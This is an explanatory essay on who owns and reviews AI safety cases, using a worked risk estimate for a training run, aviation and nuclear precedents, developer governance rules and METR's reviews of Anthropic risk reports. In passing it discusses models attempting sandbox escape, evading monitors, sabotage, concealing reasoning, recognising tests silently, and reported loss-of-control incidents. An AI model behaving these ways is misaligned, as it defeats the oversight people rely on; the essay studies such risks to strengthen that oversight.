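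The integrator and the approver should be different people, because an approver who has promised a launch date has a reason to prefer assumptions that lower the estimate from 0.13% to 0.09%.

### The figures nobody owns

In the four-team example, the roles might look like this before anyone has thought about shared causes:

| Figure | Producer | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02: the model makes a harmful attempt | Alignment researchers | Head of alignment |
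| 0.05: the attempt gets out of the sandbox | Red team | Head of containment |
| 0.1: no alert goes out in time | Monitoring engineers | Head of monitoring |
| 0.1: the response is too late | Staff who run the drills | Head of response |
| 0.01: someone makes a rushed change | Nobody | Nobody |
| 0.275: harm follows if they do | Nobody | Nobody |
| 0.0029: harm per run | Integrator | Integrator |

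The two figures without an owner account for about 94% of the risk. Each team head could truthfully say that rushed changes happen outside their component. The company could make whoever launches the runs responsible for both figures, since that person has the most control over rushed changes. But the launcher would be estimating how often they rush changes themselves, and probably wouldn't know that a change to the training tasks can also cut off the monitors' logs.

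Only the integrator sees all four components, so the integrator should answer for any figure that no team owns. The person who launches runs would still be responsible for preventing rushed changes.

An owner would soon find that the 1% is uncertain. Suppose the integrator checks the last 200 runs and finds that two, or 1%, started after a rushed change. The 95% upper bound is about 3.1%, which would raise the system estimate from 0.0029 to 0.0087. The approver should see both system estimates. An integrator who gets only a one-line summary from each team couldn't discover this, and would combine the four teams' figures and report 0.00019.

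### The problem of many hands

Suppose a rushed change leads to real damage. Everyone involved contributed to it, but each has a fair excuse. The containment team measured its 5% correctly for the configuration it tested. The monitoring team had committed to reading only the logs it received. The engineer who made the change did not know how it would affect the sandbox, and the executive who approved the run had seen four favorable estimates.

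The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. He considered two common responses. The first holds the person at the top responsible, though that person often neither knew about the mistake nor could have prevented it. Taking full responsibility then becomes a ritual that has few consequences for the leader. The second spreads responsibility over the whole organisation, so no individual has much reason to behave differently next time. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they did, what they could have known and how free they were to act otherwise.

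That works reasonably well after an accident, when investigators can reconstruct who knew what. It is less useful beforehand, because four people who each expect a small share of the blame may all leave the shared cause to someone else. The usual remedy is to make one person accountable for the whole system in advance. The main objection is that nobody can understand a model's training, sandbox, monitors and response procedures well enough to vouch for all of them.

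Britain has tested this objection in banking. Since 2016, its rules have made named senior managers personally answerable for parts of a bank. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts for days or weeks. A sister company had built the system and ran it with the help of many subcontractors. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

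The regulator penalised Abarca for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the supplier was ready. He had relied on the supplier's letter of assurance, parts of which only passed on subcontractors' statements about what they expected to have finished. The regulator did not expect him to inspect every subcontractor's work, which he could not have done.

Someone approving the training run could meet the same standard without knowing how to build a sandbox. They would have to ask who is responsible for each figure, what assumptions it depends on, who disagrees with it, and what could make several barriers fail together. If nobody present could say who was responsible for the risk of a rushed change, that would be reason enough to postpone the run.

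This kind of accountability has limits. The regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, about 600 times as much as Abarca, so most of the cost fell on the company. A company can also give the title to someone too junior to stop anything, who then takes the blame for other people's decisions. And people who fear punishment report fewer problems, so the accountable person should face a heavier penalty for concealing a bad figure than for having one.

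### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that fuel had probably leaked or overflowed onto a very hot air duct next to one of the fuel tanks. The danger had existed in some form since the Nimrod entered service in 1969, and two later modifications had made it worse.

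The Nimrod's safety case was supposed to find this kind of hazard. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2004. It left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had shown that they were under control, and 30% "unclassified", meaning nobody had said how serious they were. The fire hazard near the duct was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the Ministry the impression that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.

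The ministry had hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as its independent adviser. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's Nimrod project team had left day-to-day management to a relatively junior person. The team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

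BAE Systems was the producer, and it knew which assessments were missing. The project team was owner, integrator and approver, and it relied on BAE Systems in all three roles. QinetiQ's signature added no independent check, although it seemed to. If three organisations each read the reports independently, and each has a 0.8 probability of noticing a serious gap, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If only one of them reads the reports, the chance is 20%, even though the document carries the same three signatures.

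All three also believed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the safety case felt like paperwork. Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry write its future safety cases in-house, so that the people who depended on a case would know what was in it.

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: five connected with the ministry, three at BAE Systems and two at QinetiQ. Two of the ten were retired chiefs of defence logistics who had not worked on the safety case. He held these two responsible for cuts and reorganisations that had drawn attention away from airworthiness. This is close to Thompson's approach, because each person answered for a particular decision, even when it concerned other people's time and budgets.

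The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, and the Authority's rules require named duty holders. In the RAF these are, broadly, the commander of a station, a more senior officer responsible for a group of aircraft, and the head of the service. Each is personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying they oversee, and has to stop that flying unless the risk is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who lacks the money or authority to reduce a risk has to refer it upwards.

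Duty holders are accountable but cannot know every part of the aircraft, so the rules require a separate engineering official to know the design and certify it. It is hard to tell how many accidents this has prevented, because the ministry created a new regulator at the same time and retired the Nimrod MR2, XV230's type, in 2010.

### OpenAI's rules for a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, contains the most detailed public division of these roles at an AI developer. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It aspires for this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, but the complexity that new capabilities bring makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

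According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, a member of another team then writes a dissent. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

thezvi lists these dissents as "pre-mortems". In a pre-mortem, a technique associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. A dissenter on the four-team run would start from damage to an outside company next March and work backwards. A rushed change is much more likely to come up in that exercise than in a review of each team's figures, because nobody has to begin with the list of barriers.

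A written dissent might have helped the night before the Challenger launch in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers reversed it. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so his superior in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection. OpenAI's procedure would prevent that last failure as long as the dissent stays attached to the safety case, but it would do less to stop managers from overruling an objection they have heard.

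OpenAI does not seem to require numbers. None of the requirements listed in 卜, thezvi and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* is a probability or a numerical limit, and the dissenter could presumably describe the risk as "low". Without a common limit, each of the three approvers applies their own. A veto still helps if one of them is more cautious than the others, but it can't make up for a gap in a document that all three rely on.

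The vetoes may also be less independent than the three job titles suggest. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and the company put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. If that vice president casts the research vote and also manages the head of safety, one approver can pressure another. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, defended the change by saying that safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. He may be right that they will know more, but they will also find it harder to say no. thezvi would add vetoes for the board and technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

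The senior leaders in charge of a run have to answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and IT之家 reports that this should count in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to care about the case, but also a reason to classify fewer events as incidents. thezvi wants an attempt at serious misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a barrier stops it, which would make that harder and give the alignment team better data for its attempt rate, the 0.02 in the example.

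Some of OpenAI's measures reduce the need for anyone to make a brave decision. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically, so someone has to take responsibility for restarting it rather than for stopping it. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run when a discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate a safety case. It also wants to be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, for example into another model's training data. The owner of an estimate similarly needs a list of everyone who relies on it.

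OpenAI's list also covers residual risk, but thezvi worries that listing risks one by one leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. Assigning an owner to each listed risk would not solve that, but the integrator could own an extra entry for unlisted risks, with a rough estimate based on how often earlier safety cases missed something serious.

### Moving from one stage to the next

The Indian Express points out that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. On 18 November OpenAI described three stages: research in sandboxes, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage.

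Each move changes the calculation as well as the setting. A model that employees use for practical work has left the sandbox, so the 0.05 for containment no longer applies. With the other ordinary figures unchanged, the risk becomes

0.02 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0038

per comparable period of use, 20 times the earlier 0.00019. To bring the risk back down, the alignment team would have to show that the model makes a harmful attempt with probability 0.001 instead of 0.02, or monitoring and response would have to improve a great deal. The integrator's work therefore starts again at each stage, and an approver who sees the training estimate at the release meeting is looking at the wrong number.

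It is less clear who makes the decision at each stage. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, so either body might not see a particular decision. The 2025 Preparedness Framework is more specific about deployment. The advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees the result. The framework does not name anyone in leadership as the approver.

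### Decision rights at other developers

Anthropic's 2025 policy is more specific. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether those safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) also describes a requirement that Anthropic write an "affirmative case" for models that might pursue goals of their own, identifying the main risks and explaining how it has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so some of these details may be out of date.

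Two named people make the decision, so it is easy to find out who approved a model. But both work for the company that wants to release it, and neither the board nor the trust had to consent.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. When a model reaches an alert threshold, its plan goes to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The policy gives three councils as examples, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, but joins them with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which must approve a given plan. A committee can bring together people who understand different parts of the system, which partly answers the objection about knowledge. But each member can also assume that someone else has read the containment evidence, as the Nimrod's three signatories did.

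The self-driving car company Waymo has published a more concrete procedure. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Francesca Favaro and colleagues, describes how to decide whether a new version of the driving software is ready for public roads. It proposes a dozen criteria, including cybersecurity, performance in staged near-collisions, predicted collision risk and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Reviewers assess each criterion separately so that a low predicted collision rate can't hide a security flaw, as it could in a single averaged score.

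Waymo's approvers judge the residual risk of one release candidate, and a board of senior executives settles difficult safety questions. This arrangement fits the four roles well. Specialists produce and own the evidence for each criterion, a readiness review brings it together, and executives decide. Favaro and colleagues do not publish Waymo's pass marks, though, so outsiders can check which criteria the company uses but not whether a release candidate meets them.

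Waymo also has a large advantage over the four teams, because its cars have driven tens of millions of miles without a human driver and ordinary collisions happen often enough to count. An AI developer could copy Waymo's separate criteria and its review of each release, but it would not have comparable evidence for a very rare event, so its executives would have to accept more of the risk on judgement alone.

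### When a partner runs the test

It is harder to assign responsibility when the barriers belong to different companies. After incidents during evaluations in 2026, Meta cited a misconfiguration by its partner Irregular, a security company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers.

That explanation, if right, identifies the component that failed but not who had accepted the risk of such a failure. Under the four roles, an outside evaluator can produce and own the containment estimate, because it built the test environment and knows how it is configured. The developer remains the approver because it decides to put its model in that environment. It should also be the integrator, since it knows the most about how capable the model is and how hard it is likely to try.

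The contract between the evaluator and the developer could work like the one between the containment and monitoring teams. The evaluator would guarantee that the test environment has no route to the internet, assuming the model is no better at hacking than a specified earlier model. The developer would have to confirm that assumption before each test and report any change. Either company could show afterwards whether it had kept its side. Without such a contract, each company can say it wasn't warned, the evaluator about the model and the developer about the network.

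The evaluator could reasonably bear more of the responsibility. A developer pays for specialist testing partly because it lacks the evaluator's skills, and an evaluator that faces no consequences for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. The developer could require the evaluator to pay part of any damages. But a small testing company probably could not pay for serious harm, and people outside both companies never agreed to the arrangement.

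Other industries generally keep the operator responsible. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note that a nuclear operator stays liable for harm caused by third parties if its own security was inadequate. They argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for downstream harm, even when someone else misuses the system. The TSB case leads to a similar conclusion about relying on suppliers, because the bank's executive had to check the supplier's readiness and could not just cite its letter.

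A shared evaluator can also introduce the same fault at several companies without any of them knowing that the others are affected. Suppose five developers use the same evaluator, and it copies one network setting into all their test environments. Each developer's integrator might put the chance that the setting is faulty at 1% and assume that a fault would affect only that developer. But because the setting is shared, the public faces a 1% chance that all five models are exposed at once. Only the evaluator knows that all five share the setting, so its contracts should require it to tell every customer when it finds a fault in one environment.

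### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its duties on the company. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it is carried out. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not require the company to name an accountable individual or to publish a probability.

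The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out responsibilities within a company in more detail. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board or board committee, and ownership of those risks to the executives and managers whose work creates them. Another executive, who must not also run research or product development, has to support and monitor the process. Somebody must also provide assurance to the board, for instance through an internal audit.

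The monitoring executive is the code's closest equivalent to an integrator. Under the code, this person should not run research, which would exclude OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, although OpenAI could give the job to someone else. The code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but allows them to do so in words. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to its models in Europe.

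OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May to meet both sets of requirements, names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for complying with the Californian law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's most capable general-purpose models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the code there, under the oversight of its own directors. Regulators therefore know which company to contact. But the directors in Ireland presumably depend on colleagues elsewhere for almost everything they know about a training run, so the objection about one accountable person also applies to a whole subsidiary.

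OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, and from loss of control over a model. It publishes descriptions of risk tiers but not the probabilities. It also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. Those conditions could prompt teams to reopen claims in a safety case, if each condition had an owner watching for it.

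Governments have also begun to go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. California's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. According to thezvi, Florida's attorney general asked a court that September to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its guardrails.

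In American negligence law, a company can be liable even if it did what everyone else in its industry does. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats did not carry one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost in a storm. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards may already carry legal weight, because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable.

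Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later turned the comparison into a formula. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose harm from the training run would cost outsiders $10 million, and a configuration check would halve the share of runs with a rushed change. The check would lower the probability of harm by about 0.0014 per run, and so the expected loss by about $13,700. If the check costs $1,000 per run, a company that skips it would have trouble defending itself.

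This calculation requires an estimate of the risk from rushed changes, and a company's lawyers may decide it is safer not to write such estimates down. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation instead reduces liability, because it shows that the company took care. That seems right for a company that acts on its estimates. But a company that calculated the $13,700 and still skipped the $1,000 check would probably do worse in court than one that had never made an estimate. Companies will still have an incentive to avoid making estimates unless regulators also penalise those that make none.

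## How safety cases are reviewed

Suppose the company gives an outside reviewer the safety case for its training run, including the system estimate of 0.0029. The reviewer can check the logic, evidence and numbers, and look for omissions. Checking the logic requires little more than the document, but finding an omission can require access to most of the company's records and staff.

### What a reviewer can check

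The reviewer checks the logic by asking at each step whether the higher claim could be false even if all the lower claims were true. A list of common fallacies helps. William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues published one in 2006, drawn partly from mistakes in real safety arguments. One fallacy is the argument from ignorance, such as concluding that a sandbox has no way out because nobody has found one. Another is concluding that a system is safe because each of its parts is, when safe parts can be unsafe in combination.

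Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and concluded from this that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation, for instance if models ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction. A careful reader could have noticed this gap in the logic without seeing confidential material.

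To check the evidence, the reviewer repeats some of the tests. The reviewer needs the model, the sandbox as the company actually configures it, and the freedom to choose which tests to repeat. A small number of repeated tests can expose a large error. If 5% of escape attempts succeed, as the containment team claims, there is a less than 2% chance that four or more of 20 attempts will succeed, compared with about 59% if the true rate is 20%.

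The reviewer checks the numbers by making the estimate again. The reviewer should get the team's data and assumptions but not its answer, because people who have seen a figure tend to stay close to it. The data must include any trials the team discarded, with the reasons. Given the seven teams' experience with the ammonia plant, a factor of three between two estimates is no cause for alarm. If the estimates differ by a factor of 100, the team and the reviewer have probably made different assumptions, and the reviewer's main job is to find out what they are.

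Omissions are the hardest to check, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't in the document. The usual method is to list the ways the run could cause harm before reading the company's list. With two reviewers working separately, the overlap between their lists also gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Suppose one finds 12 hazards, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's hazards, so perhaps that reviewer finds half of all hazards, which would put the total at

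12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The two reviewers have found 16 hazards between them, so about four are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It underestimates the total if some hazards are more obvious than others, because both reviewers will find the obvious ones. Four is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess.

The reviewers also need to read incident records and change logs and talk with staff. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned the cables of several safety systems at once. Someone who reviewed each system separately could easily have missed that their cables ran through the same space.

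Sometimes the company doesn't know about the omission either. According to a cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It then revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Readers of the earlier report could not have discovered the gap, but a reviewer with access to the classifier's logs might have.

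A clean review should reassure management more if the reviewers were likely to find a flaw. The company put the chance that its argument was unsound at 5%, which gave a total risk of 0.0053 per run. If the reviewers had a 70% chance of finding a serious flaw and found none, Bayes' rule lowers the 5% to about 1.6% and the total to 0.0036. If they saw only a summary and had a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the total falls just to 0.0050. A company can estimate the detection rate by planting a few errors in a copy of the case, although planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones.

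### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program missile experiment with Knight, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers try to build safe systems and usually think they have succeeded, so if they are then asked to argue that a system is safe, they will collect support for that view. In her opinion, safety engineers add something only when they try to show that the system is unsafe.

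In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed that people tend to test a guess with examples that fit it. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers had to increase. Many guessed something narrower, such as "go up by two", and tested it with sets that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Only six were right the first time they announced an answer. A containment team makes the same mistake if it stages only the attacks it designed the sandbox to stop.

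The main evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five employees did not choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but apparently not the other 11, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Following up only the worrying answers can correct those that overrated the model, but it would miss any employees among the other 11 who misread the question and underrated it.

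METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard to change their answers, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this person as a "no".

The survey also had a simpler defect, which was that its lowest answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at 0.1%, so the survey could not support the conclusion that the risk was "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

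Haddon-Cave's remedy after the Nimrod fire was for the British military to rename its safety cases "risk cases", although a new name won't do much if the people writing them still expect approval. Defeaters and OpenAI's written dissents make it someone's job to argue the other side. That person may go easy on colleagues who want to launch, which is a good reason to bring in outsiders. A company can also state in advance which results would change its mind. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR asked the company to make clear which evidence would have changed its conclusions if the results had been different, and to predict how its models would perform before testing them.

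Leveson's objection is strongest when a team writes the safety case after finishing the system. A case is still needed, because a search for dangers never shows that it has gone far enough. Before the run starts, someone has to claim that the remaining risk is acceptable and give reasons. The people who look for dangers should start earlier, and someone else should make that claim.

### The reactor safety study

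One of the best-documented reviews of a disaster probability concerns American nuclear power. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began studying how likely serious reactor accidents were. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the study, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final report, known as WASH-1400, in October 1975.

Rasmussen's team used event trees, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. The calculation for the four teams is a small event tree. Rasmussen's team used fault trees to estimate the probability that a safety system fails. These trace the failure back to faulty valves, faulty pumps and human error. The team put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year. In the executive summary, they estimated that 100 reactors together had about a 1 in a million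 chance each year of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more, roughly the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

After several years of criticism, the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In September 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed their margins of error were "greatly understated". It blamed poor data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures that share a cause.

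The study's treatment of shared causes shows what a reviewer of numbers can find. When Rasmussen's team did not know how strongly failures depended on each other, it sometimes calculated the two extremes, full independence and complete dependence, and took their geometric mean. For two pumps that each fail one time in 100, the extremes are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, but nothing about the pumps makes that value more likely than others in the range. For the four-team example, the extremes are 0.00019 and 0.02, and their geometric mean is 0.0019, which is only by luck fairly close to the 0.0029 that includes the rushed change.

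The group also complained that the calculations were very hard to follow from beginning to end, and that the executive summary described the report poorly and was easy to misuse. The group thought the peer review had been poor. But it approved of event trees and fault trees and wanted the NRC to use them more widely.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and roughly half its core melted. The accident was evidence against the study's estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year, but did not disprove it. American power reactors had run for around 500 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 2.5% chance of a core melt over that period.

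In the Three Mile Island accident, a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, and Lewis's group had warned that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The study's ranking of dangers was more useful than its estimate of the total risk, as the ammonia plant exercise would also suggest. Lewis's findings came nearly three years after the final report, and an AI developer could not wait that long for such a review.

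### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. It began with the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, which covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would sabotage something important and contribute to a later catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. METR saw the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's abilities. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for instance that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability.

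One of Anthropic's answers on the checklist turned out to be doubtful. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have discovered this from the document alone, and Anthropic might not have looked again if METR had not asked.

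An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that the model might have misaligned aims it didn't write down, and might recognise tests without saying so. METR still thought this was unlikely to matter much, because of experience with earlier models and this model's limited abilities.

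Some of METR's checks were limited. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, but had spoken to only one volunteer by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer models.

In March 2026, METR (2026) again agreed with Anthropic, concluding that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak, and said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May it came to a similar conclusion about automated research. It would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the report alone, but its own tests and months of public use persuaded it.

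In both cases Anthropic's conclusion held up better than its argument, but Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it released the model. A company that has to wait for such evidence is testing the model on its customers, which is tolerable only while the worst plausible outcome is limited.

Later reviews differed mainly in how much METR could see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing from the text, and METR changed no conclusions while Anthropic reviewed it.

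METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), published in November, drew on far more internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher describing her colleagues' work, thought the evidence showed that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been passed.

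METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk, so the public cannot check part of the argument. METR was still free to disclose that the redactions existed and whether they mattered.

In the four of these reviews that state an overall verdict, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. Anthropic may have been right each time. METR also accepts no payment for this work, according to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR still depends on the companies' goodwill for the next review, so it would help if other organisations with different backgrounds reviewed the same reports.

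### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

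Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission, while those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval.

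Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

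Reviewers may not have time to check all the evidence in a safety case, but checking a sample can still be useful. Suppose a risk report rests on 100 pieces of evidence and a team of six has time to check 20, chosen at random. The team has about a 68% chance of finding at least one serious error if five pieces are seriously wrong, but only a 20% chance if one is. Random checks can therefore detect general carelessness fairly well but could easily miss a single fatal mistake. The team would do better to check the evidence that the conclusion depends on most.

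METR had tried similar work elsewhere. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that allowed more access and editorial independence than earlier ones. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports on a deep-access pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors followed in November.

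The other plans are less advanced. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to form a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

| Form of scrutiny | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR team inside Anthropic | Access began in October |
| OpenAI's four outside assessors | Agreements signed in November |
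| Safeguard checks at capability thresholds | Proposed by OpenAI on 30 November |
| SAFA | Planned for early 2027 |
| Annual audits in Illinois | Due from 2028 |

*People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI argues that common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind its rivals.

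To decide when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the piece of text that actually came next at each of *N* points, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity is better.

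A model's perplexity depends on how the company cuts text into pieces. Suppose two models each give the same passage a total probability of 10⁻²⁰. A model that cuts the passage into 10 pieces has a perplexity of 100, while one that cuts it into 20 has a perplexity of 10, although neither predicted the passage better. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character on an agreed text. But Infocom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do.

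### Whether a review can stop a release

METR's reviews of the risk reports came too late to stop the release of the models they covered. The November review appeared almost four months after the 15 July cut-off, and Anthropic had released several newer models by then. Under Anthropic's current policy, risk reports come out every three to six months, and, as thezvi notes, the company will only "work towards" comprehensive public review by outsiders. Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the pilot report, sees an advantage in the reports being unable to block a release by themselves, because their writers have less reason to play down the risk. He may well be right, but then something else has to be able to block a release.

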